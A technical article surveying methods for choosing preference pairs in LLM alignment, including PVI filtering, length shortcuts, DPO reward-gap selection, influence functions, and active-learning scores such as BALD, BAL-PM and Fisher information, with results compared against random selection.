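The filter did little for UltraFeedback. Preference accuracy rose by less than half a point and reward accuracy fell by 1.35 points. Without a random subset of 34,000 pairs for comparison, it isn't clear whether PVI selected better pairs than chance would have. Zhang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's preferences are hard to learn, based on the low preference accuracy, but Mistral's reward accuracy with the full pool was almost the same as on HH-harmless. The scoring model is a more likely problem, since T5-base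 extracted an average of only 0.0247 bits per pair from UltraFeedback. A well-calibrated model that was equally confident about every pair would reach that average by being right about 59% of the time, so the sign of a single score is weak evidence of whether that pair's label is correct.

Very low scores are more informative. Zhang and colleagues read the eight HH-harmless pairs with the lowest PVI and judged three to be mislabelled and three ambiguous. In one pair, a person asks how to steal from a cash register at work, and the reply labelled as better offers a comprehensive guide. The pair's PVI was −1.92 bits, which means T5-base gave the recorded label a probability of about 13%.

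They also divided UltraFeedback into five bands of 12,000 pairs by PVI and trained a model on each. The middle and upper-middle bands gave the highest reward accuracy, and the lowest band gave the worst. This gives some support for removing the lowest-scoring pairs from this pool too, but the highest-scoring pairs were not the best ones to keep.

### Length as a shortcut

A model can predict a verdict for a bad reason, such as the length of the responses. Conditional V-information measures what an input $X$ adds once the model already has some feature $U$ of it:

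$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y\,|\,U) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\,|\,U) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\,|\,U,X).$$

To estimate how much usable information about the verdict the full input adds to the feature, one fine-tunes a model on the feature alone and another on the feature together with the full input, then subtracts the second model's average loss on held-out pairs from the first's. If the difference is close to zero, the feature already contains everything about the verdict that this family of models can use. Zhang and colleagues treat anything below 0.01 bits as zero.

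They applied this to SHP, which has 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments and treats the comment with more upvotes as preferred. The feature was the difference in word count, which they removed by repeating the shorter comment until it was as long as the other.

| Input to T5-base | Already given | Bits about the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Nothing | 0.117 |
| Length difference | Nothing | 0.066 |
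| Full text | Length difference | 0.069 |
| Text with lengths equalised | Nothing | 0.031 |
| Full text | Text with lengths equalised | 0.073 |

Length alone thus carries more than half as much usable information as the full text. The text adds 0.069 bits beyond length. In the helpfulness part of the same Anthropic dataset as HH-harmless, length carried 0.037 bits and the text added 0.079, so length was a weaker shortcut there.

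These estimates are rough. The last two rows imply that the full text and the equalised text together carry 0.031 + 0.073 = 0.104 bits, less than the full text alone. Extra input can't reduce V-information, so the errors must be at least as large as the 0.01-bit threshold. The effect of length is well above that.

PVI doesn't distinguish a good reason for a verdict from a shortcut. In one hypothetical pair, the labeller preferred a long, padded answer. Given only the answers' lengths, a model assigns this verdict a probability of 0.80, and adding the text raises it to 0.82. In another pair, the labeller preferred a short answer because the long one contained a mistake. Length alone gives this verdict a probability of 0.20, and the text raises it to 0.60. The ordinary PVI is 0.71 bits for the first pair and 0.26 for the second, so a selector that prefers high PVI ranks the first pair higher.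 If the model had failed to detect the mistake and the probability had stayed at 0.20, the second pair's PVI would have been −1.32 bits and the filter would have removed it, even though such pairs could teach a model that longer answers aren't always better.

The pointwise version of conditional V-information reverses the order of the two pairs. It compares the probability given the text and the length with the probability given the length alone, which gives $\log_2(0.82/0.80)=0.04$ bits for the first pair and $\log_2(0.60/0.20)=1.58$ for the second. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler rule to filter for length instead. They dropped the SHP pairs in which one comment was more than twice as long as the other, which cut the training set from 199,000 pairs to 110,000. The trained model's average response fell from 108.8 words to 56.6, while preference accuracy fell by only 0.11% and reward accuracy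 stayed about the same.

### Three scores that give the same ranking

Later papers on pruning preference data rarely mention PVI, but several use scores that are equivalent to it. A model trained with DPO has an implicit reward for each response, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$. The reward gap $\Delta r$ of a pair is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The model gives the recorded verdict a probability of $\sigma(\Delta r)$, and without the input that probability is 0.5. The DPO loss and the PVI of the pair are therefore

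$$\text{loss} = -\ln\sigma(\Delta r), \qquad \text{PVI} = 1+\log_2\sigma(\Delta r).$$

A gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 and a PVI of 0.82 bits, a gap of 0 gives a loss of 0.69 and a PVI of 0 bits, and a gap of −2 gives a loss of 2.13 and a PVI of −2.07 bits. If one model computes all three scores, the pairs with a large gap are also those with a low loss and a high PVI. The methods below differ in which model supplies the probability and in which end of the ranking they keep.

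### Keeping the easy pairs

Selective DPO, the method in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), keeps the pairs with the lowest loss, which it treats as the easiest. It splits the pool in half at random, trains a model on each half and measures that model's loss on the other half, so it never scores a pair with a model that may have memorised the pair's label. It does this three times, averages each pair's losses, and trains the final model on the easiest pairs, in order from easy to hard.

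Mistral-7B trained on the easiest half of UltraFeedback had a length-controlled win rate of 27.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1% for ordinary DPO on the full pool. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 24.9% and 18.2%. The uncorrected win rate rose more, from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses, as one would expect if some of the easy pairs are those where length predicts the preferred response.

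They argue that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity, rather than being mislabelled. With Qwen2.5 models on a smaller, cleaner pool, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs also didn't prevent the drop in performance. But reversing every label in a group only helps if most are wrong. If a third were wrong, the reversal would leave two thirds wrong. Hard pairs also did more damage in UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled examples, so labelling errors may still account for part of the damage.

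In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) also keep pairs with large gaps, which they call margins. They reason that noise in the labels pulls a model's estimate of the reward towards zero. If the labels were random, the best estimate would be no preference. Pairs with large margins are less likely to have reversed labels, and selecting them moves the estimate back away from zero.

Their method, BeeS, combines two margins. One is the implicit reward gap of a 3-billion-parameter model that has trained on 2,000 random pairs from the pool. The other comes from a separate reward model. BeeS converts each margin to a probability that the label is right, on a linear scale with cut-offs at both ends, and combines the probabilities as if they were independent evidence:

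$$P = \frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

If the two sources give a pair probabilities of 0.95 and 0.20, its combined score is 0.83, slightly less than if both gave it 0.70. If either probability is zero, the combined score is also zero. Deng and colleagues found that the implicit and external margins were only weakly correlated, so the two sources often disagree.

They compared different regions of each ranking by training Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs at a time. TL;DR is a set of summaries of Reddit posts, and HH is Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The figures are win rates with GPT-4 as the judge:

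| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Implicit margin, largest | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| Reward-model margin, largest | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| Reward-model margin, near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
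| Reward-model margin, most negative | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| IFD difference, largest | 1.75 | 11.25 | 72.05 |
| IFD difference, near zero | 41.25 | 90.00 | 83.60 |
| IFD difference, most negative | 55.25 | 64.50 | 54.53 |
| BeeS | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |

Selecting the pairs with the most negative margins did much worse than random selection on all three pools, whichever model supplied the margins. Selecting pairs with large margins usually did well, but on TL;DR the pairs with the largest implicit margins were also worse than random, and only the combined margins were reliable on all three pools. In a larger test, Llama-3-8B trained on 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs selected by BeeS had a length-controlled win rate of 19.53% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.32% for the full pool and 12.33% for 6,000 random pairs.

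The IFD rows show the chosen response's IFD minus the rejected one's, and are the only direct test here of the PMI between a prompt and its responses. Under the usual definition, a large positive difference means the labeller chose the response about which the prompt gave less information per token. Training on such pairs gave very poor results for summaries, which ought to depend heavily on the post. The opposite selection beat random only on TL;DR, so a developer who didn't know the pool couldn't have known in advance which end of the ranking was safe to use.

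### Keeping the hard pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, choose the opposite end. They compute the gap with an 8-billion-parameter model that has already been through several rounds of preference training, and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. After DPO on those pairs, another 8-billion-parameter model had these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

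| Pool | Smallest gaps | Random 10% | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

The gains over random selection are about 1 point each, but they are consistent. A reward model trained on the selected Skywork pairs also scored higher, reaching 0.759 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. Training on a random 10% gave 0.719, and training on the full pool gave 0.781. Choosing the longest pairs gave 0.730, so length accounts for only part of the gain.

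Two arguments support selecting pairs with a small reward gap $\Delta r$. The norm of the DPO loss gradient is $\sigma(-\Delta r)\,\|\nabla\Delta r\|$, up to a constant factor, so pairs with small gaps should give stronger updates. The entropy of the predicted verdict is also highest when the gap is zero, because each response then has a predicted probability of 0.5 of being preferred.

Neither argument fits the procedure well. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by signed gap, with the most negative first. At a gap of −3, the predicted verdict has an entropy of only about 0.28 bits, because the model gives a probability of about 95% that the label is wrong. If more than a tenth of the pairs have negative gaps, which is likely in a noisy pool, the selected 10% consists entirely of such pairs. The gradient argument also concerns the gap of the model being trained, but the method uses the gap of a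 different model. When DPO starts, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so every pair has a gap of zero and a weight of one half.

The results on SHP suggest that the very bottom of the ranking contains bad pairs. A reward model trained on the lowest 5% scored 0.628 on RewardBench, compared with 0.706 for the lowest 10% and 0.711 for the lowest 15%. The low score at 5% probably isn't mainly due to a shortage of data, since 5% of SHP is still about 19,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the selection from Skywork.

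### Why the results disagree

Part of the dispute comes from using "hard" for both a gap near zero and a strongly negative one. With a gap near zero, the model has no clear preference. With a strongly negative gap, it confidently prefers the rejected response. Deng and colleagues found that the loss on pairs with negative gaps fell as quickly during training as the loss on pairs with large positive ones, while the loss on pairs near zero levelled off higher. A model can easily learn to reverse its preference, so a high loss before training doesn't show that a pair is beyond its capacity.

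The results for negative gaps still conflict directly. On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues' win rate fell from 82.86 to 37.02 when they trained on the most negative implicit margins, while Qi and colleagues' selection, which ranks from the same end, slightly beat random selection. The scoring model may explain some of the difference. A lightly trained model may give very negative gaps mostly to wrong labels. A heavily trained one may have learned to favour a certain style or length, and so give negative gaps to many correct labels that go against that preference. Those pairs would be useful for the same reason as the short answer in the example above. Neither paper tests this by scoring one pool with both kinds of model and training the same target model on each selection.

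The share of pairs kept also matters. Qi and colleagues report that Selective DPO did worse than random selection on UltraFeedback, scoring 16.69% against 17.53% for random. But they kept only 10% of the pairs, while Gao and colleagues kept 50% and warn that keeping a very small share leaves only the simplest examples. Qi and colleagues also describe Selective DPO as using policy margins and reward-model uncertainty, which doesn't match Gao and colleagues' description, so the two groups may have tested different procedures.

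Zhang and colleagues may have found that the middle bands were best because of how they measured success. They tested whether the model ranked held-out pairs correctly, including close ones. Deng and colleagues tested the quality of the model's written answers, for which a few thousand clear contrasts may be enough.

Pairs with a small reward gap can also be useful when both responses are good. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) rate the responses to each prompt with a language-model judge, a reward model or a comparison with a reference answer. They keep the 33% of samples whose responses have high scores that vary little. On MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Evol-Instruct, models trained on these samples matched or beat models trained on the full dataset. The reward gap alone can't identify these samples, because two excellent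 answers can have the same gap as two useless ones.

### Measuring influence instead

Difficulty scores don't show whether a pair improves the model. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) starts from the leave-one-out effect, the change in validation performance when a model trains with and without a given pair. Retraining for every pair would cost far too much, so influence functions approximate the change in validation loss from the gradients:

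$$I(d) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top} H^{-1}\nabla \ell(d),$$

where $\ell(d)$ is the loss on pair $d$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that the pair raises the validation loss and a negative value that it lowers it, as *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) explains for reward models. Without $H^{-1}$, this is the comparison of gradients on which LESS relies.

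Unlike the gap, influence can distinguish a wrong label from a hard but correct one, because reversing the label reverses the direction of the pair's gradient and therefore the sign of its influence. But the sign is only as reliable as the validation set. If the longer response is usually preferred there too, pairs that teach the model to favour length will appear helpful.

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* modifies the influence function to correct its tendency to overrate some pairs, and finds that a pair that helps one model may harm another. The paper therefore combines several scores that take less compute and depend on the model in training, so that their errors partly cancel, and reports better alignment with less data. Gao and colleagues similarly found that a 7-billion-parameter model did better with its own ranking than with one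 from a 3-billion-parameter model. Qi and colleagues, however, found that three different scoring models selected data of similar quality, with RewardBench scores between 0.749 and 0.759.

### Building pairs that raise PMI

A developer can also avoid doubtful labels by constructing pairs in which the preferred response is already known. *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026) does this with a method called MIPO. For each prompt $x$, the model writes one response to $x$ and another to a random, unrelated prompt. The first becomes the preferred response to $x$ and the second becomes the rejected one, and the model trains on these pairs with DPO.

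Nam and colleagues show that this training maximises the PMI between prompt and response under the base model. A short calculation explains the connection. Given two responses $y_w$ and $y_l$, the odds that $y_w$ is the one written for $x$ are

$$\frac{p(y_w|x)\,p(y_l)}{p(y_l|x)\,p(y_w)},$$

and the logarithm of these odds is $\text{PMI}(x;y_w)-\text{PMI}(x;y_l)$. DPO fits the reward gap to the same log-odds. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the result is

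$$\pi_\theta(y|x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(\text{PMI}(x;y)/\beta\big).$$

If a prompt makes one response eight times as probable but makes a stock reply no more likely, then with $\beta=1$ the first response gains a factor of eight over the stock reply. The trained model should therefore give fewer generic answers.

In tests on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, MIPO improved personalisation by 3% to 16% over prompting methods, and by 51% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. It also improved results in mathematics and multiple-choice questions by 1% to 20%, without extra data or outside supervision. (*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) applies PMI to existing pairs, but uses it to adjust training settings instead of choosing pairs.)

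The gains in mathematics are surprising, because MIPO never checks whether an answer is correct. If the base model writes a wrong solution, that solution still becomes the preferred response, and its PMI with the problem may be high. Contrasting the preferred response with an unrelated one can train the model to use the details of the question, but not to distinguish a correct solution from one that is relevant but wrong.

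## Which response pairs are worth asking people to compare?

A score for choosing which pairs to label must be computed before the labeller's answers are known, so it must average over the possible answers. The standard information-theoretic choice is expected information gain, the average amount by which an answer would reduce uncertainty about a reward model's parameters.

### Averaging over the possible answers

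Suppose the labels collected so far, $\mathcal{D}$, leave a reward model's parameters $\theta$ uncertain, so that many different settings fit them about equally well. If people compare a new pair $x$ and return a verdict $y$, the expected information gain is

$$H(\theta|\mathcal{D}) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(\theta|\mathcal{D},x,y)\big],$$

the entropy of the parameters now minus their expected entropy once the verdict is in. This is very hard to compute directly. A reward model can have millions of parameters, and the developer would have to update it separately for every candidate pair and every possible verdict.

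Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided both problems by turning the formula around. The gain is the mutual information between the parameters and the verdict, and mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals

$$H(y|x,\mathcal{D}) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y|x,\theta)\big].$$

The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the separate predictions. Both terms are for a single choice between two responses, and the same set of fitted models can score every candidate pair. Houlsby and colleagues called the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) because the gain is high when each parameter setting gives a confident prediction but the predictions conflict.

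Two response pairs can have different gains even if the reward models' average predicted probability that people prefer response A is 0.5 for both. If every model predicts 0.5 for the first pair, the average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If half the models predict 0.95 for the second pair and half predict 0.05, the average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each individual prediction has only 0.29 bits, so the gain is about 0.71 bits.

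The original formula gives the same result. Before the verdict, the two groups of models are equally credible, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which group is right. If people prefer A, the weight of the group that predicted A rises to 0.95 and the other group's weight falls to 0.05, which leaves 0.29 bits.

### Noise that more labels can't remove

Ranking by predictive entropy, the first term alone, doesn't separate these two pairs, because both score 1 bit. Houlsby and colleagues describe how selectors of this kind can repeatedly choose examples with noisy labels in classification.

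Preference data contain a lot of this noise. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) say in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* that labellers usually agree 60% to 75% of the time. If 60% of people prefer A, even a perfect reward model predicts A with probability 0.6, and each new label has an entropy of 0.97 bits however many the developer collects. Ranking by predictive entropy would therefore keep this pair near the top, whereas its expected information gain falls towards zero as the models converge on 0.6.

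The second term of the formula removes the label noise, leaving only epistemic uncertainty. When Melo and colleagues replaced the information gain with predictive entropy in their selection method, the resulting reward model was substantially worse.

### Why batches fill up with near-duplicates

Expected information gain is calculated for one question at a time. In practice, a developer sends out hundreds of pairs together, because people label in parallel and retraining after each answer would take too long. If the developer chooses the pairs with the highest individual gains, many of them will be versions of the same question.

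Suppose the pool contains ten copies of the 0.95/0.05 pair. Each has a gain of 0.71 bits, so all ten rank equally high. But once the developer gets an answer for the first copy, the models' average prediction for the second is about 0.9 in favour of the same response, and its gain falls to 0.17 bits. The ten separate gains add up to 7.1 bits, although there was only 1 bit of uncertainty to resolve.

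A method called BatchBALD addresses this by calculating the gain from the whole batch jointly. The number of possible combinations of verdicts doubles with each pair, however, and Melo and colleagues consider even greedy approximations impractical at this scale. Their own method, BAL-PM, keeps the separate gains and adds a bonus for unfamiliar prompts:

1. Run a frozen language model over the pool once, and record its internal vector at the end of each prompt and at the end of each response.
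2. Train several small networks, or heads, on the labels collected so far. Each head turns a response's vector into a reward.
3. Compute the expected information gain $U$ of every unlabelled pair from the heads' predictions.
4. Select the pair with the highest $U+\beta e(x)$, where $e(x)$ is the bonus for its prompt and $\beta=0.01$. Update the bonuses and repeat until the batch has 320 pairs.
5. Have people label the batch, then retrain the heads from scratch.

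The language model itself never trains, so one GPU can handle the whole process even when the base model has 140 billion parameters.

The bonus comes from an estimate of the entropy of the selected prompts. If a distribution is spread out, points drawn from it tend to lie far apart, so one can estimate its entropy from the distances between neighbours. The usual estimator would measure distances only among the prompts selected so far. Early on these are so few that the nearest neighbours are far away, and the estimate is poor. BAL-PM instead measures distances in the whole pool and then counts the selected prompts nearby. Without the terms that are the same for every prompt, this gives

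$$e(x) = \log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big).$$

Here $D(x)$ is twice the distance from prompt $x$ to its 13th-nearest neighbour, $n(x)$ is the number of selected prompts within that neighbour's distance of $x$, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. A prompt in a sparse region has a large $D(x)$ and starts with a high bonus. With $d=1$, the first selected neighbour lowers the bonus by 1, the second by 1/2 and the third by 1/3.

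In the theory, $d$ is the number of dimensions of the vectors, which is in the thousands for these models. Melo and colleagues treated it as an adjustable setting and chose 1, so the bonus is more a tuned measure of novelty than an accurate entropy estimate. Using the whole pool seems to help. On one of their two datasets, BAL-PM needed about 20% fewer labels than a version with the usual estimator, and on the other the two did equally well.

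### How many labels did BAL-PM save?

The main pool held 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and people had already judged which summary in each pair was better. The selector received each judgment only after choosing the pair. Melo and colleagues then measured the average log-probability that the reward model assigned to people's judgments on 50,719 other Reddit pairs and on 2,284 pairs of news summaries, a kind of text absent from the pool.

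BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same performance on Reddit, and 68% fewer on news. With about 24,000 labels, it matched a reward model trained on the entire pool. It also beat selection by perplexity and three versions of BALD that add randomness to avoid duplicates.

BALD alone was no better than random selection on Reddit, although it helped on news. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had reported a similar failure in 2022 with an ensemble of fully fine-tuned models. Repeated prompts are a likely cause. The pool has only about 14,000 distinct prompts, each with several pairs of summaries. About 70% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were distinct, and one batch contained the same prompt more than ten times. For most of training, every prompt in a BAL-PM batch was different. A version of BAL-PM that used only the prompt bonus did worse than the full method,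 so variety doesn't explain all of the gain.

These savings count only the labels used for training. Melo and colleagues also used 33,083 labelled pairs, more than BAL-PM selected, to decide when to stop training and to tune the settings. The comparison with random selection is still fair if both methods used these pairs, but a developer starting without labels would have to pay for a validation set as well.

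### Choosing pairs by Fisher information

Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters, gives another way to score unlabelled pairs. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to the last layer of a reward model. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in pair $i$, and let $p_i$ be the predicted probability that people prefer the first. The score of a batch is

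$$\det\Big(\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top\Big).$$

Unlike FisherSFT, this score keeps the factor $p(1-p)$, which gives more weight to pairs whose responses are close in predicted reward. Shen and colleagues compare a pair with very unequal rewards to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. The best pairs also have responses that differ a lot in their features.

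Since $p(1-p)$ is also highest for pairs on which people are evenly split, it can't distinguish noise in the labels from what the model hasn't yet learned. A "past-aware" version of the score does this indirectly, by adding the information from earlier labels to the matrix. Another comparison similar to those already labelled then adds little, even if its label is still unpredictable. If the uncertainty about the parameters is roughly Gaussian, maximising the determinant of this matrix minimises the parameters' entropy, which is also BALD's aim.

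Finding the best batch exactly is too hard, so Shen and colleagues give each pair a fixed score, based on how much the determinant would change if the pair had slightly less weight in the full candidate set. This brings back part of the duplication problem, because two exact copies always score the same and a selector that takes the highest scores will usually pick both or neither. A pair does still score lower if the candidate set contains many similar pairs.

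The experiments compared eight selection methods, including random selection, predictive entropy and BatchBALD. The responses came from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Both versions of the Fisher score generally gave the best reward models and the most stable results over five runs. Both scores worked better with smaller batches, which are practical because retraining this small reward model on 10,000 labels takes only minutes.

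A stronger reward model supplied the labels in these tests, so they don't show how well the method works when people disagree. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) still presents Fisher information as a theoretically grounded framework for choosing what to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a different design objective, with a problem-specific guarantee on the number of labels needed.

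### Using the gradients of the model to be aligned

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue that a better reward model might not lead to a better language model, because the reinforcement learning that follows may not make full use of it. In *ActiveDPO*, they therefore choose pairs using the language model that they are training with DPO.

For each pair, ActiveDPO computes the gradient of the implicit reward for each response and subtracts one from the other to get a vector $g$. It then selects the pair with the largest

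$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g},$$

where $V$ accumulates the matrices $gg^\top$ of the pairs selected so far. Suppose $V$ starts as the identity matrix and the first selected pair has $g=(1,0)$. A copy of that pair then scores 0.71, while a pair with $g=(0,1)$ scores 1. Because $V$ changes after every selection, the method penalises duplicates within a batch as well as between batches.

Much like the Fisher score, this rule greedily maximises $\log\det V$, but it has no factor of $p(1-p)$, so a pair with a confident prediction can score as highly as an even match. Lin and colleagues justify the rule with a bound on the error in the estimated reward gap. Their proof covers wide, fully connected networks, and they argue that the result extends to transformer language models.

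To save computation, Lin and colleagues take gradients for only a small set of added parameters. As in LESS, they compress the gradients and ignore their magnitudes, so that short responses don't dominate. They report that ActiveDPO consistently produced better aligned models than earlier selection methods, across several models and datasets. The methods use the same number of labels but different amounts of computation. In each round, ActiveDPO generates new responses to every prompt in the pool and computes their gradients, while random selection needs responses only for the prompts that people will label.

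### Does the aligned model improve?

Melo and colleagues evaluate BAL-PM's reward model but leave the effect on an aligned language model to future work, apart from an artificial test in which prompts and responses are single numbers. In that test, reward models that predicted verdicts better also led to better choices of response. Shen and colleagues had the reward model pick the best of 500 responses, and the model that had supplied the labels scored their method's picks higher. They didn't train a language model on the result. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which selects pairs using a running estimate of each response's quality, compares selection methods on both reward-model benchmarks and the performance of the trained language model.

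*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the aligned model directly. It used online DPO, in which the model being trained writes the responses and a judge (here another model) labels the selected pairs. It compared selecting pairs at random with a two-step method that first selected the prompts on which the model's responses had the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Both methods used the same number of labels.

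The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model to the one before DPO. The accuracy change is the average over seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points. These are the results for harmlessness, averaged over three runs:

| Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
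| Beaver | Llama-3.2-3B | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.25 | −0.37 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.2 | 60.5 | +0.02 | −0.58 |
| | Gemma-2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7 | 96.5 | −11.54 | −0.88 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 96.7 | −5.33 | −2.07 |
| | Gemma-2B | 78.9 | 97.4 | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1 | 72.7 | +0.20 | −0.78 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9 | 61.5 | +1.18 | +0.29 |
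| | Gemma-2B | 73.6 | 72.7 | +0.30 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5 | 78.5 | +0.06 | +1.18 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| | Gemma-2B | 68.5 | 65.1 | +0.33 | +0.79 |

Each method had the higher win rate in six of the 12 cases. With GPT-5-mini, probably the most capable of these judges, random selection had the higher win rate in all three cases, once by almost 19 points.

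The largest differences in accuracy come from three settings in which random selection seems to have led to a collapse. In each setting, its results varied so much that one of the three runs probably failed badly. Active selection had no failures like this in those settings, and Oh and colleagues suggest that it may stabilise fragile models. But the difference between three failures in nine runs and none in nine could still be due to chance.

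A useless model can also have a high win rate, because the same judge labels the pairs and measures the win rate. As Gemma-2B trained with the Beaver judge, its responses shrank from an average of 206 characters until, by step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty. By then the win rate had risen above 70%. A selector that fits such a judge more efficiently could make the model fail this way sooner.

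Active selection took about 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training, compared with 9 for random selection. The extra three minutes of GPU time might be worthwhile if active selection saved people dozens of comparisons, but here it produced no consistent gain over random selection with the same number of labels.

This experiment doesn't test expected information gain. The first step uses the entropy of the model's own output, which can be high simply because a prompt allows many good answers. The second step favours pairs in which one response is predicted to win clearly, while BALD favours pairs with conflicting predictions and the Fisher score favours pairs predicted to be close. No one has yet tested BAL-PM or the Fisher score in the same way, by having people label the pairs and then evaluating the resulting aligned language model.

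### When the reward models are wrong together

BALD is only as good as the set of models whose predictions it compares. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2023) uses a preference model with only a few weights, so it can sample from the whole range of weights that fit the answers so far. This is infeasible for a neural network, so BAL-PM uses a limited number of heads instead. The heads all train on the same labels and the same frozen features, so they can easily share a mistake.

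Suppose most labels so far have favoured the longer response. Every head may then give a 0.95 probability that people will prefer a long, padded answer to a short, correct one. Because the heads agree, the expected information gain is zero, and BALD ranks the pair last. If people compared the two answers and chose the short one, the surprisal would be 4.3 bits, and the label would correct an error in every head.

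The gain can also be close to zero because the features miss a difference between the responses. If two solutions to a problem differ in one digit, the frozen model may give them almost the same vector. Every head then predicts about 0.5, and the pair scores like one on which people really are evenly split. The formula treats the heads' agreement as knowledge, but here they agree because they share features that barely distinguish the two solutions.

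BAL-PM's prompt bonus offers some protection because it can select an unfamiliar prompt even when the heads agree. But the bonus doesn't depend on the responses, so it won't help find an unusual answer to a familiar prompt. Melo and colleagues also warn that nonsensical prompts could get high bonuses if the language model scatters them widely. They expect better language models to reduce this problem, but the saving on Reddit stayed at 31% to 33% when they replaced a 7-billion-parameter model with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

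Fisher scores and ActiveDPO don't need an ensemble, but they also depend on what the features or gradients can distinguish. A developer can check for errors that the ensemble heads share by spending part of the labelling budget on random pairs. If the heads all assign a probability of about 0.95 to predictions that are right only 70% of the time, their agreement is not a good reason to leave similar pairs unlabelled.

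## Do these scores beat random selection and simple rules?

Most of the reported gains come from the researchers who proposed the method. Fewer researchers have compared several scores without proposing one of their own, and their results are much less favourable.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

Results from two selection methods are hard to compare unless both methods use the same pool and the same budget. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) found that even closely related studies of selection for a target task differed in pool, budget, data representation and similarity measure, so their algorithms could not be compared systematically.

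The budgets should match in tokens as well as in examples, because some rules select much longer responses than others.

Differences in the number of training steps matter most when the baseline is the full pool. With 128 examples per step, three passes over Alpaca's 52,000 pairs take about 1,220 steps, and three passes over 5% of them take about 61. A learning rate that suits one run may not suit the other, so a subset can score higher than the full pool just because nobody tuned the learning rate for the full pool.

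Random selection also needs several draws, because some random subsets are better than others. If a language model judges the answers, the comparison needs a correction for length, or a rule that selects long responses will score higher just because it makes the model verbose.

### Selecting from a million examples

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, selected 10,000 examples from each of two large pools. OpenHermes has over a million examples, mostly machine-written, and WildChat has about 440,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT. They compared each method with five random draws. The scores below are averages over tests of reasoning, mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction-following, and the random means come from the five published results:

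| Training data | OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | OpenHermes, Llama3-8B | WildChat, Qwen2-7B | WildChat, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 59.73 | 57.17 | 61.65 | 54.58 |
| Random, mean | 58.11 | 53.00 | 59.16 | 53.35 |
| Random, range | 57.04–59.26 | 51.64–54.01 | 58.52–59.55 | 52.79–54.35 |
| IFD | 55.13 | 48.69 | 57.43 | 53.08 |
| Highest total surprisal | 54.02 | 47.59 | 60.39 | 54.10 |
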